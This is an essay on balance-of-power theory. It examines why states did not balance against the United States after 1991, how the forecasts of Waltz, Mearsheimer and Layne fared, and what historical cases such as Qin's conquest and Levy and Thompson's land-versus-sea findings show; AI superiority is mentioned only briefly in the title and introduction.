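# Why other states did not balance against the United States after 1991, and whether the same would hold for a state with decisive AI superiority

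## What does it mean to balance against a powerful state?

In international politics, balancing means trying to check a stronger or threatening state by building up one's own armed forces or forming alliances. European states did this against a series of powers that tried to dominate the continent, from the Habsburgs to Nazi Germany. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States had no equal left, and a leading theory in the field implied that other states would eventually arm and ally against it. For decades no such coalition formed. Scholars still disagree about why, and their disagreement also bears on how governments would respond to a state with decisive superiority in artificial intelligence, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state.

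### Anarchy, great powers and polarity

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements, rather than chaos. A government whose neighbour invades can ask other states for help, but no higher authority can compel them to send it. In *Grand strategy*, an explainer for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, McCallion (2024) draws the usual conclusion that states have to look after their own security, and that a weak state on its own is exposed to a strong one because power is always unevenly spread.

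A great power is a state strong enough to compete militarily and politically with the strongest state in the system. Polarity is the number of great powers: a system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. The single great power in a unipolar system is called the unipole. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) count a state as a great power, or "pole", only if it has an especially large share of the world's capabilities and excels in every component of them: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. They report that scholars broadly agree that at least four states met this standard before 1945, two by about 1950, and only the United States by the 1990s. Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Russia and China remained considerable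 states after 1991 and can be called "major powers", but none was in the same class as the United States.

Unipolarity describes how resources are distributed, while hegemony is a relationship in which one state dominates enough to set the terms on which others act, without necessarily ruling them. The world can be unipolar without the leading state being fully hegemonic, and writers who confuse the two end up arguing about different things. In 1999, for example, the political scientist Samuel Huntington denied that the world was unipolar, on the grounds that Washington could not settle important international issues alone. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) replied in *American Primacy in Perspective* that Huntington had changed the definition, since the term had originally meant only that no second power could sustain a rivalry with the first.

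### Waltz's mechanism

Neorealism, the theory that made the years after 1991 look strange, explains the main patterns of international politics by anarchy and the distribution of power among states. Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The theory's argument about balancing has few premises.

Waltz's argument begins with anarchy, meaning that states have only themselves to protect them. He assumes that states want at least to survive. Some may want much more, even to rule all the others, but the argument does not require every state to be aggressive. No government can be sure what another intends, and even one that reads its neighbour correctly today cannot know who will hold office there in twenty years. Promises of restraint offer little security because nobody can enforce them. Concentrated power is therefore dangerous to other states, whatever the state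 that holds it says now.

Weaker states can reduce the danger from a powerful state in two ways. They can turn more of their own wealth, technology and people into military strength, which Waltz called internal balancing, or they can ally with other states, which is external balancing. How much they rely on each depends on the number of great powers. McCallion notes that the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies all over the world during the Cold War, but the military strength each built for itself mattered more because there was no third great power whose support could shift the balance of power. Alliances matter far more when there are three or more great powers.

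States that neglect their defence lose wars, territory or independence, and other states copy those that do well. Because of this competition, balances of power tend to form again after power has become lopsided. Waltz compared this to a market, where firms that care only about their own profits produce a price that none of them intended. Similarly, a balance can form even if no government values balance for its own sake.

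Waltz also explained why states should not join the winner. In a party leadership contest, rivals back the front-runner once the result is clear, because losing does not endanger them and the winner has posts to hand out. Among states, the winner may endanger everyone, including the states that helped it. Secondary states that are free to choose should therefore prefer the weaker side, where they are safer and more appreciated.

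Waltz did not say when states would balance or which ones would do so, and he did not claim that they would succeed. According to lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare, states often leave balancing to others, but the theory holds that it happens eventually. Because the theory sets no deadline, it is hard to refute, which is one reason the argument over the American case has lasted so long.

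### Policies and outcomes

Balancing is a policy of arming or forming alliances against a powerful state, whereas a balance of power is a rough equilibrium between states. Governments may balance and still fail to restore an equilibrium, and one may also return without balancing if poorer countries grow rich for reasons unrelated to fear of the strongest state. A rise in another country's share of world output is therefore not, by itself, evidence of balancing.

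Governments facing a powerful state also have alternatives to opposing it. Bandwagoning is aligning with the stronger or threatening side, for safety or for gain. Buck-passing is leaving the burden of balancing to other states. Hedging is keeping ties with two rival powers without clearly committing to either, as insurance against both.

The wars against Napoleon include examples of all of these. Austria, Russia and Britain balanced against France in 1805 by fighting it together, but Napoleon crushed the Austrian and Russian armies at Austerlitz. Prussia had stayed out and let others do the fighting, and a year later it faced the French army almost alone and collapsed within weeks. Bavaria sided with Napoleon and gained territory and a royal crown for its ruler. In the first half of 1813 Austria, still formally France's ally, offered to mediate between Napoleon and his enemies while it rebuilt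 its army. It joined Russia, Prussia, Britain and Sweden against him only in August, and the coalition took Paris the following spring. States had pursued a policy of balancing against France for two decades before it produced a balance of power, and several of the eventual victors had spent part of that time neutral or on the French side.

### American power in the 1990s

The American share of world output was large throughout the 1990s and grew towards the end of the decade. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Share of World Gross Domestic Product*, which uses International Monetary Fund data, gives it as 26.8 per cent in 1991, 25.0 per cent in 1995 and 29.8 per cent in 1999. Part of that movement reflects changes in the dollar's exchange rate rather than in American output.

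Military spending was even more lopsided. The United States accounted for 27 per cent of the world total in 1987, 36 per cent in 1993 and 33 per cent in 1997, according to figures reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation. Sköns, Loose-Weintraub and colleagues (2001) estimated 37 per cent for 2000 in *Military expenditure and arms production*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

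The United States held this position while cutting its military budget by about a quarter in real terms between 1990 and 2000. Russia cut its spending by over 60 per cent between 1992 and 1998, and West European spending stayed flat after 1995. Russian spending then rose by roughly 44 per cent in two years, but Sköns and colleagues calculated that in 2000 it was still only 10 per cent above French spending and 85 per cent below American spending.

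The table compares the United States with the six major powers. The output figures come from the U.S. Department of State's *The Size of the G-8 Economies*, which uses World Bank data. The military budgets come from a Congressional Research Service compilation, and the military research and development figures come from Sköns and colleagues.

| | Output, 1999 ($ billion) | Military spending, 1999 ($ billion) | Government military R&D, 1998 ($ billion) |
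|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,152 | 281.0 | 39.8 |
| Japan | 4,347 | 43.2 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 2,112 | 32.6 | 1.6 |
| Britain | 1,442 | 36.5 | 3.9 |
| France | 1,432 | 38.9 | 3.6 |
| China | 989 | 88.9 | 1.6 |
| Russia | 401 | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| The six together | 10,723 | 275.1 | 13.2 |

The figures for China and Russia are rough. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Spending by Foreign Nations* lists two estimates of China's military budget: $74.9 billion for 1997, from the State Department, and $39.5 billion for 1999, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. Using one such estimate rather than another changes the totals but not the ranking at the top.

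By these figures, the American military budget was slightly larger than the other six combined, and the United States spent three times as much as they did on new weapons technology. The burden was still light, since military spending took 3.0 per cent of American output in 1999, compared with the average of nearly 10 per cent that Ikenberry and colleagues give for 1950 to 1970.

Budgets understate the American lead in global military reach. More than two decades after the Soviet collapse, Monteiro reported in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that American forces ran or could use over 1,000 facilities in more than 140 countries, and that the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen ocean-going navies combined. Monteiro thought that other nuclear-armed states might avoid defeat in a war on their own territory, but that none could compete with the United States across the globe.

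### What a counter-coalition would have looked like

According to the same table, China and Russia together produced about 15 per cent as much as the United States in 1999. Japan, Germany, Britain and France together produced slightly more than the United States, but all four were American allies, and three hosted American troops. A coalition could therefore have matched the United States in the 1990s only if several American allies had changed sides.

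Hard balancing, the military kind, would have been visible. Several major powers would have raised defence spending at once, and as a share of national income, because a budget that only keeps pace with a growing economy shows no special effort. They would have spent the money on forces useful against American ones, such as submarines, long-range aircraft and missiles, and satellites. Governments would have signed treaties that bound them to fight together, set up joint commands and planned for war with the United States. Germany and Japan would have asked American troops to leave. Brooks and Wohlforth's main test for real balancing is whether a state gives something up to do it, and they found no major power willing to do so. Most had been spending a shrinking share of national income on defence since 1995.

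The European Union had the wealth to be a great power but was far from having the military capacity. In 2002, by Brooks and Wohlforth's account, it was struggling to assemble a force of 60,000 for peacekeeping and humanitarian work, and it lacked the transport aircraft, aerial refuelling and intelligence for even that. To count as a great power, it would also have needed a central authority able to send its member states' armies to war.

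Other behaviour can be mistaken for balancing. Greece raised its spending on military equipment by 42 per cent in real terms between 1987 and 2000, and Turkey by 235 per cent, according to Sköns and colleagues, but both belonged to NATO and were hardly arming against the United States, which led it. Military budgets in South Asia grew by 23 per cent between 1998 and 2000, years in which India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and fought each other in Kashmir. A state may sell arms only because it needs money, and states can sign a joint declaration against domination by one power with almost no effort or risk. Some scholars would still count part of this as soft balancing, the use of institutions, diplomacy and economic measures to constrain a dominant state without opposing it militarily. Scholars dispute whether soft balancing should be called balancing, but it is not what Waltz described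 in 1979.

### The puzzle

After 1991 every condition in Waltz's argument still held. There was no authority above states, they still wanted to survive, and one of them had more power relative to the rest than any state in modern history. The German commentator Josef Joffe, whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, summed up the expectation: "Power begets superior counterpower; it's the oldest rule of world politics." But the major powers formed no military coalition against the United States, and its principal allies stayed allied. One explanation is that the gap in power was so wide that balancing looked hopeless or ruinously expensive. Another is that states balance against threats rather than power, and most governments did not feel threatened. Nuclear weapons may have made the major powers safe enough without a coalition. Many states benefited from the American-led order or from American protection.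 Governments may also have been too divided or too weak at home to act, or may have misjudged how strong the United States was. Some scholars dispute that balancing failed to occur, arguing that states did resist in softer forms than the theory had led people to expect, or that balancing was merely slow.

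## What did realists predict after 1991, and what happened?

Realism, the school of thought to which neorealism belongs, holds that states under anarchy have to compete for power and security. Three realists published forecasts between 1990 and 2000 that were specific enough to check. John Mearsheimer expected Europe to become more dangerous, Christopher Layne expected new great powers by 2010, and Kenneth Waltz expected NATO to wither and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. Most of this did not happen, and scholars have argued ever since about how much that weakens the theory.

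### The forecasts

In *Back to the Future*, written before the Soviet Union dissolved, Mearsheimer (1990) predicted what would happen if Soviet forces left Eastern Europe, American and British forces then left Germany, and NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact stopped functioning as alliances. Europe would become multipolar, with Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy as its major powers. Mearsheimer credited the peace since 1945 to bipolarity, the rough military equality of the two superpowers, and their nuclear arsenals. Without these, he expected more wars and crises in Europe than during the Cold War, though fewer than between 1900 and 1945. He thought that nuclear weapons would probably spread, and he recommended that they spread only to Germany. Trouble might start in Transylvania, a part of Romania with about two million Hungarian inhabitants, or on the German-Polish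 border.

He also thought that the Soviet threat held NATO together and that the United States would probably abandon the Continent once that threat disappeared. He conceded that smaller forces and a surviving NATO were "also quite likely", but he did not work out what would follow from that.

Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. Layne argued that economies grow at different rates, so the leader's share of world power shrinks over time. Competition pushes states that have become sufficiently rich to acquire the other attributes of a great power, and the presence of a dominant state gives them another reason to do so quickly. A Pentagon draft that the press obtained in 1992 proposed deterring potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger role. Layne thought that any such attempt to preserve unipolarity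 would fail.

Waltz gave no date for when other powers would balance the United States. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he named Germany or a West European state, Japan and China as possible great powers, and expected the United States to stay ahead of them for some years. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), his candidates were the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, in a more distant future, Russia. He was sceptical about Europe because, although it had the people, money and weapons, it could act abroad only by consensus. He thought the new balance was forming in Asia.

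Waltz thought unipolarity would not last because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because even a restrained one gives other states reason to worry. Japan's wealth gave it interests all over the world, and he thought a state with most but not all of a great power's instruments was exposed to states that had the ones it lacked. He called a decision not to become a great power a "structural anomaly" that would be hard to sustain. Japan was close to a nuclear-armed China and a North Korea that might soon have the bomb, and it had doubts about American protection. Waltz expected its reluctance to build nuclear weapons to fade along with memories of the Second World War. He had also expected NATO to dwindle and finally disappear, because an alliance has no purpose without an adversary.

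### The record to 2010

NATO grew from sixteen members when the Soviet Union broke up to twenty-eight by 2010. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, seven more formerly communist states in 2004, and Albania and Croatia in 2009. France, which had left the alliance's integrated military command in 1966, returned to it in 2009. Waltz had suggested in 2000 that mounting troubles might halt the expansion.

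American troops stayed too, with about 100,000 in Western Europe when Waltz wrote in 2000. Mearsheimer was wrong to expect them to leave once the Soviet threat was gone. Because only the Soviet army left, his forecast for a Europe without the superpowers has never had a proper test.

Europe became more violent after the Cold War, roughly as Mearsheimer had forecast, but the rivalry among major powers that he expected to cause the violence never developed. By his own count, Europe's two armed conflicts between 1945 and 1990 killed no more than about 15,000 people, whereas the wars in the former Yugoslavia killed well over 100,000. Europe remained far less violent than before 1945, as he had also predicted, and Van Evera, in *Primed for Peace*, was right to call him a "qualified pessimist". Kissane, in *Offensive Realism and Central & Eastern Europe after the Cold War*, infers from the peace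 that followed across the continent that something was wrong with Mearsheimer's account, but this overstates how peaceful the 1990s were. The deaths in Yugoslavia, however, came from the collapse of a multinational state. Britain, France, Germany and the United States quarrelled over Bosnia without arming against one another. Germany confirmed its border with Poland by treaty in 1990, and Hungary and Romania signed a treaty in 1996.

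The nuclear forecasts were less accurate. Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that settled its reunification. No new nuclear power emerged in Europe, and by 1996 Ukraine and Belarus had given up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Japan did not build nuclear weapons either, even though one of the pressures Waltz had described grew much stronger when North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009. Japan instead drew closer to the United States and invested in missile defence.

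The theory also predicted higher military spending by other powers, but Germany and Japan, two of the richest candidates to balance against the United States, did not spend a larger share of national income on defence. Germany's share fell from about 2 per cent in the early 1990s to less than 1.5 per cent in 2010. Japan's stayed near 1 per cent, and its defence budget shrank slightly in most years after 2002. Meanwhile, the American share of world military spending rose from 37 per cent in 2000 to about 43 per cent in 2010, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

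China and Russia raised their military budgets quickly and signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but the treaty did not oblige either to defend the other. No major power formed a military alliance against the United States in these two decades, and no second great power emerged by 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), published before his deadline had passed, Layne wrote of his own and Waltz's predictions: "Obviously, these predictions were wrong."

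### Waltz's defence

Waltz conceded less, arguing in a 2000 article that NATO had disappeared "in a basic sense" because nobody could say whom it protected its members against. In July 1990 the allies had announced that they would draw up new force plans together, but by the end of the month the main European members had each announced large cuts without waiting for the plans. He thought that NATO survived as a means for Washington to control European foreign and military policy, and that realists had underestimated "America's folly" in keeping and enlarging it.

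The cuts of 1990 are good evidence that a common threat had held the allies' military planning together, but they do not vindicate the forecast. If a dominant state can preserve an alliance for decades because it wants to, the loss of an enemy is not enough to predict the alliance's end. Washington was not alone in wanting the alliance to continue. Waltz quoted a European diplomat who said, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." He concluded that a hegemonic power may suppress balancing in a region. That is plausible, but it means that a state's great power can both provoke and prevent balancing, and his theory does not specify which effect will be stronger.

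He had a simpler explanation for why balancing was slow elsewhere. The coalitions that defeated Napoleon and the two that won the world wars all broke up after victory, and enough great powers remained to form a new balance. There were several in 1815 and two in 1945, but only one in 1991, so other states had to become great powers before they could balance against it.

This explains why no equilibrium returned within a few years, but it explains less well why other states did not try to restore one. Japan's output in 1999 was nearly half that of the United States. By most estimates the Soviet economy had never been much more than half as large as the American one, yet the Soviet Union competed as a superpower for four decades by spending a very large share of its income on arms. Japan had the resources to attempt something similar and did not try. A shortage of existing great powers cannot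 account for that decision or for Germany's falling military budget.

Waltz's main defence was that his theory had never predicted when states would restore the balance. It describes the pressure that an unbalanced system puts on states, and he left it to theories of foreign policy to explain how and when particular governments respond. He wrote that, in historical perspective, the new balance would come "in the blink of an eye".

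### Layne's defence

Layne accepted that the forecasts had failed and tried to explain why. He now thought that realists had overlooked how American power attracts other major states even while it worries them. Domestic problems had also limited what Russia, China, Germany and Japan could do. Balancing against a state that was already dominant was harder than balancing against one that was still rising, because a challenger had no strong partner to protect it and risked punishment by the United States.

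He then argued that states had tried to balance, and that the survival of unipolarity does not prove otherwise. One form of balancing was what he called leash-slipping, in which a state that does not fear attack by the dominant power builds up its forces so that it can act without that power's permission. His examples were Britain's attempt to lead a "third force" between 1945 and 1948, Charles de Gaulle's independent French nuclear force of the 1960s, and the European Union's security and defence policy, which dates from 1999 and led to the plan for a force of 60,000. The Clinton administration insisted that the EU policy must not diminish NATO, duplicate its capabilities or discriminate against allies outside the Union.

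States can try to balance and fail, as those defeated at Austerlitz did, but those states at least made sacrifices in the attempt. Brooks and Wohlforth's test is whether a state gives something up in order to balance, and the European example does poorly on that test. By 2010 the European Union's standby units were battlegroups of about 1,500 troops each, it had never sent one into action, and many of its members had let their defence budgets shrink. The American objections show that officials in Washington took the plan seriously, but not that Europeans did. Almost every middling power would also like more freedom of action, and if wanting it counts as balancing, then balancing is nearly universal and no longer tells us much about how states respond to concentrated power. Even if the European efforts did count as balancing, they would not make Layne's 1993 forecast true, because he predicted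 new great powers and those efforts produced none.

Layne again gave dates in his revised forecast, expecting new great powers to emerge "in the next decade or two" and doubting that American hegemony would survive until 2030. William Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that it might last as long as the bipolar era had, which Layne calculated to mean until about 2030. Their forecasts then differed by at most about twenty years.

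### Could the prediction have failed?

Critics object that a prediction without a date cannot be proved wrong. However many years pass without a new balance, one may still form later. The philosopher Karl Popper made the general point that observation can confirm an unlimited claim of this kind but can never refute it. In 1997 the political scientist John Vasquez made a related criticism of realist work on balancing. He argued that realists kept adding new versions of the theory to accommodate awkward cases, until almost any behaviour supported one of them.

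A theory can be tested even if it gives no date. Seismologists cannot say when the next large earthquake will strike a given fault, but they can estimate how often such earthquakes occur, and observations can show that an estimate is too high. Similarly, if a serious counter-coalition had a fixed 5 per cent chance of forming in each year of unipolarity, the probability of twenty years without one would be about 36 per cent (0.95^20), so two quiet decades would be unremarkable. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the probability falls to about 12 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is about 1 per cent. The real chance surely varies from year to year, so these figures are only a rough guide. The record to 2010 is strong evidence against the quick response that Layne expected in 1993 and weak evidence against a slow one.

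Waltz's wording was often closer to a prediction that balancing would come quickly. He said that theory could not supply a date, but in the same article he wrote that "Multipolarity is developing before our eyes" and that states with great-power economies become great powers "sooner or later, usually sooner". These are loose claims about timing, and by 2010 Germany and Japan had counted against them for two decades.

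A second defense of the theory is harder to refute. Waltz called it a "numerical fallacy" to suppose that his theory fails if states side with the strong more often than they oppose them. He claimed only that major states have a strong tendency to balance "when they have to". Defenders can use that condition to excuse any failed prediction, unless there is a way to tell when states have to balance without first looking at whether they did. Waltz gave part of an answer for Japan, which he expected to build nuclear weapons once it no longer trusted American protection. But if countries protected by the dominant state don't have to balance against it, the prediction no longer covers Germany, Japan, Britain or France, and applies mainly to China and Russia.

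That narrower prediction could be proved wrong. It implies that a major power outside American protection, with a growing economy and disputes with Washington, should build forces to use against the United States. If China had become rich but kept a small army, a coastal navy and a few vulnerable missiles, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

### Does China's rise rescue the forecast?

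China did not do that, and Waltz deserves some credit for naming it early. In 2000 he thought it could sustain growth of 7 to 9 per cent for another decade or more, and it grew even faster. He also wrote that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard". But that remark weakens the case for his mechanism. Chinese growth took off after the economic reforms of 1978, when the world was bipolar and China was moving closer to the United States. The government had ample reason to want a richer country whatever the United States did. Economists could have made the same projection from the growth figures, without Waltz's theory.

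Layne described China as "prebalancing", by which he meant closing the economic and technological gap first to avoid provoking the United States with a premature arms build-up. He took Beijing's talk of a "peaceful rise" as a sign that its leaders feared American preventive action. They may have feared it, but a government interested only in prosperity would also pursue growth and reassure its customers, so this evidence does not show which motive China had.

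Up to 2010, China's choice of weapons supports Waltz better than its level of military spending does. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis over Chinese missile tests. In the following years China bought submarines and destroyers from Russia and developed missiles that could hit ships and air bases in the western Pacific. These forces were meant to keep the American navy at a distance, as we would expect from internal balancing. But Chinese military spending stayed at roughly 2 per cent of national income through the 2000s, so the budget grew mostly because the economy did.

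Waltz cited with approval Charles Kegley's view that a return to multipolarity would vindicate realists. This is too weak a test, because uneven growth can end unipolarity without any state balancing. China's rise supports the realist claim that American dominance would not last forever, and its choice of weapons suggests that fear of American power shaped at least one major state's forces. But the realists of the 1990s also expected the pressure to balance to change the behaviour of rich and capable states generally, including American allies, and Germany and Japan felt able to ignore that pressure for twenty years.

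## How often has one state come to dominate the others?

The lack of a coalition against the United States is surprising only if dominant states usually provoke one. Waltz thought they did, writing in 1993 that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". He had earlier written that states in China's Warring States era competed much as European states did, but that era ended in 221 BC, when one state finished conquering all the others.

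### Ancient and non-European systems

Scholars built balance-of-power theory on modern European history, so European evidence cannot show that it holds everywhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory on other systems, using eight case studies published in full in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). Two of the eight studies concern Rome. The table lists the systems and the main outcome in each.

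| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of the region before it collapsed |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | An alliance of Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BC and after | Rome came to rule the whole coastline |
| India | About 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha grew into an empire covering most of the subcontinent |
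| China | To 221 BC | Qin conquered every rival |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China headed a hierarchy, with Korea and Vietnam paying tribute |

Kaufman and colleagues classed a system as hierarchic if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. Rome qualified even though it never ruled the Parthians or most of the German tribes. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and they counted a state as balancing only if it acted to check a potential hegemon of the whole system. They classed a king who joined the strongest power against a local enemy as bandwagoning.

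They looked at behaviour as well as results, because states might try to balance and fail. The theory did badly on results alone. In their cases, they wrote, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Their concluding chapter also counts, by decade, the major powers in a larger set of historical systems. According to a reader's note on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), they concluded that balancing had played a part only about half the time. Nexon (2009) reviewed the book with three others in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and thought that together they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that equilibrium is the normal condition of international politics. Sociologists who study the same long periods agree that dominance is common. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary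 Perspective*, write that every complex and hierarchical system of societies went through periods in which one society rose to power over the rest.

None of this directly measures how often a would-be hegemon faces an opposing coalition. A count of decades measures how long an arrangement lasted, so an empire that survives for 300 years counts as thirty hegemonic decades, although balancing may have failed only once. Empires also leave archives and monuments, so historians probably know more about the systems that one state conquered than about those that stayed divided.

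### How Qin defeated six rivals

A long balance can end, as it did in ancient China. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. For more than three centuries, the Chinese system worked roughly as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC. Jin, Wu and Wei each later tried to dominate the others and failed, and Qi tried and failed twice.

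Until 356 BC Qin was weaker than the other great powers. It then carried out reforms that its rivals had tried only in part. Its officials governed through prefectures, counties, townships and villages down to the individual household. They gave land to all registered men, taxed nearly everything above subsistence, and conscripted soldiers from the whole male population. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of 95 between 356 and 221 BC.

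Other states formed an alliance in response to only eight of those 51 wars, or about one in six. Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

Qin's six rivals recognized the danger, and by the 320s BC Chinese strategists had a name, *hezong*, for uniting weaker states against domination. But each rival wanted its neighbours' land, and they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin often invaded while they were fighting each other. For a long time it was also unclear which state to fear. Qi decisively defeated Wei in 341 BC, and Qin did not catch up with Qi until 288 BC. When a large coalition did form, in 284 BC, it crushed Qi and left Qin as the obvious leader.

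Qin's rulers worked hard to keep their enemies from uniting. In 312 BC they offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost badly, while Qi stayed out of the war. In 279 BC Zhao, the rival best able to resist Qin, agreed to a peace that let Qin invade Chu without fear of an attack from behind. Qin took the western half of Chu, and in 262 BC it attacked Zhao. After two years without a victory, Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have a capable commander dismissed, and Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat.

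By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that its six rivals together could no longer match it. She does not think the outcome was certain even then. Ten years later an alliance under a single general from Wei pushed Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Qin completed its conquests between 230 and 221 BC, and each rival state fought alone.

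Most of these decisions were defensible when rulers made them. In 279 BC, for example, Zhao avoided a war that it might have lost. But the rivals could have stopped Qin without heavy losses only while they were still unsure that it was the main threat. By the time they were sure, most of them had lost their best armies. Copying Qin's reforms had also become harder, because the rivals had lost territory and men that they needed for reform.

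Europe may have escaped empire as much because its states were badly organised as because they formed coalitions. French and Habsburg rulers after 1494 hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices, so they could rarely finish a war or absorb what they had conquered. In Hui's view, the balance between them reflected their weaknesses more than their strength. Revolutionary France brought in conscription and national taxation, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to conquering Europe as Qin had conquered the other Chinese states.

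According to Hui, six bids for domination failed in China before Qin's succeeded. Some failed because of alliances and others because the conqueror overreached. The system still ended in empire, since one success was enough. If other states had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each bid, they would have only about an 11 per cent chance of stopping ten in a row (0.8^10). Long periods of hegemony can therefore occur even if most bids for it are stopped.

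The ancient cases are also limited as evidence about 1991. Assyria, Rome and Qin became dominant by annexing their neighbours, whereas the United States took no land from any great power and rose to dominance because the Soviet Union broke up.

### Leading powers on land and at sea

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), Jack Levy and William Thompson asked whether states respond to all dominant powers in the same way. The claim that states balance against a potential hegemon was old, but Levy and Thompson observed that scholars had rarely if ever tested it systematically. Their data cover five centuries, starting with the French invasion of Italy, which drew Europe's major states into a single system. They distinguished the leading land power in Europe from the leading sea power in the world, and compared how concentrated each kind of power was with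 how often, and in what numbers, other great powers allied against the leader.

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarized their earlier work, which found that great powers had systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that the pattern at sea was close to the reverse of Waltz's prediction. They report that coalitions against the leader were much less frequent in the global maritime system than in Europe, and became fewer and smaller as sea power became more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. If the United States belongs with the earlier Dutch and British sea powers, we should not have expected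 a coalition against it in the 1990s.

According to an extract reproduced in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a large army can cross a border, occupy territory, depose a government and impose a new social order, which are the things states care most about preventing. A fleet can do none of them without an army. Sea powers usually keep smaller armies and have less reason to invade other great powers, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. A government may resent poor terms of trade or a foreign navy's control of shipping routes, but it fears invasion far more.

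A great power may also ally with a leading sea power to get help against a threatening neighbour, to trade on good terms, or to share the spoils of a war that it expects the sea power to win. Leading sea powers tend to be the leading economies, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Britain mostly wanted to prevent any state from controlling the European continent, which put it on the same side as the states that a would-be conqueror would threaten first. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, draws a similar contrast between a maritime outlook and a continental one, in which "the currency of power is land" and neighbours have historically been the main enemies.

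The argument covers only relations between great powers. Indians and Chinese in the nineteenth century had good reason to fear British sea power, which carried armies to weaker countries and forced open their markets. Great powers have also sometimes joined forces against the leading sea power. France and Spain joined the American colonists' war against Britain in 1778 and 1779, and the Dutch were fighting Britain by the end of 1780. That same year, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to protect neutral shipping from the British navy. Such coalitions were uncommon, but the one that fought Britain contributed to its loss of thirteen colonies.

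The United States also fits the category imperfectly. It kept a large force in Western Europe throughout the 1990s, and its aircraft could bomb targets far inland. Levy and Thompson respond that leading sea powers have also become leading air and space powers, which gives them newer means of controlling the routes that all states use. That is true, but a bomber over a capital is more alarming than a frigate offshore, even if neither can occupy the country.

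### Islands, oceans and shipbuilding

In a 2011 reply to Levy and Thompson, David Blagden argued that insularity, meaning separation from other great powers by water, might explain their results better than naval strategy does. Britain and the United States had large navies, but they were also hard to invade and poorly placed to invade others. If the sea itself reassures other governments, the leader's fleet and interest in trade may do little to explain why they don't balance against it.

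The Dutch are the best case against an explanation based only on insularity. Levy and Thompson count the Netherlands as the leading sea power of the seventeenth century, even though it had land borders. England and France attacked it together in 1672, which seems to support Blagden. But by 1674 England had left the war, and Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor were fighting on the Dutch side because they feared the French army more. This suggests that a sea power with land borders is easier to attack, but that its neighbours still prefer it to a strong land power.

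Japan shows that being an island is not enough to reassure other states. It invaded China in 1937 and South-East Asia in 1941, and by the end of the war China, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all fighting it. The arrival of Japanese armies alarmed other governments, which fits Levy and Thompson's reasoning about armies. But Japan was never the leading sea power, so its case provides little evidence for or against their statistical findings.

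Blagden's other objection was that a count of alliances misses internal balancing, since a government that fears a foreign navy can build ships without signing a treaty. In 1889 Britain formally adopted the goal of a fleet as large as the next two combined, with French and Russian shipbuilding in mind. Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898. Janzekovic's dissertation on the balance of power at sea shows that early modern observers were already measuring one another's naval strength, and traces how states reacted when that strength rose or fell.

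Alliances are still worth counting because a treaty usually shows whom its signatories fear, whereas a government may order warships to protect trade, impress voters or keep shipyards open. Levy and Thompson asked whether states *ally* against the leading power, and the objection does not undermine their answer. But their answer does not establish the broader claim that states do not balance against sea powers. A count of alliances would also miss China's naval build-up, the form that balancing against the United States is most likely to take.

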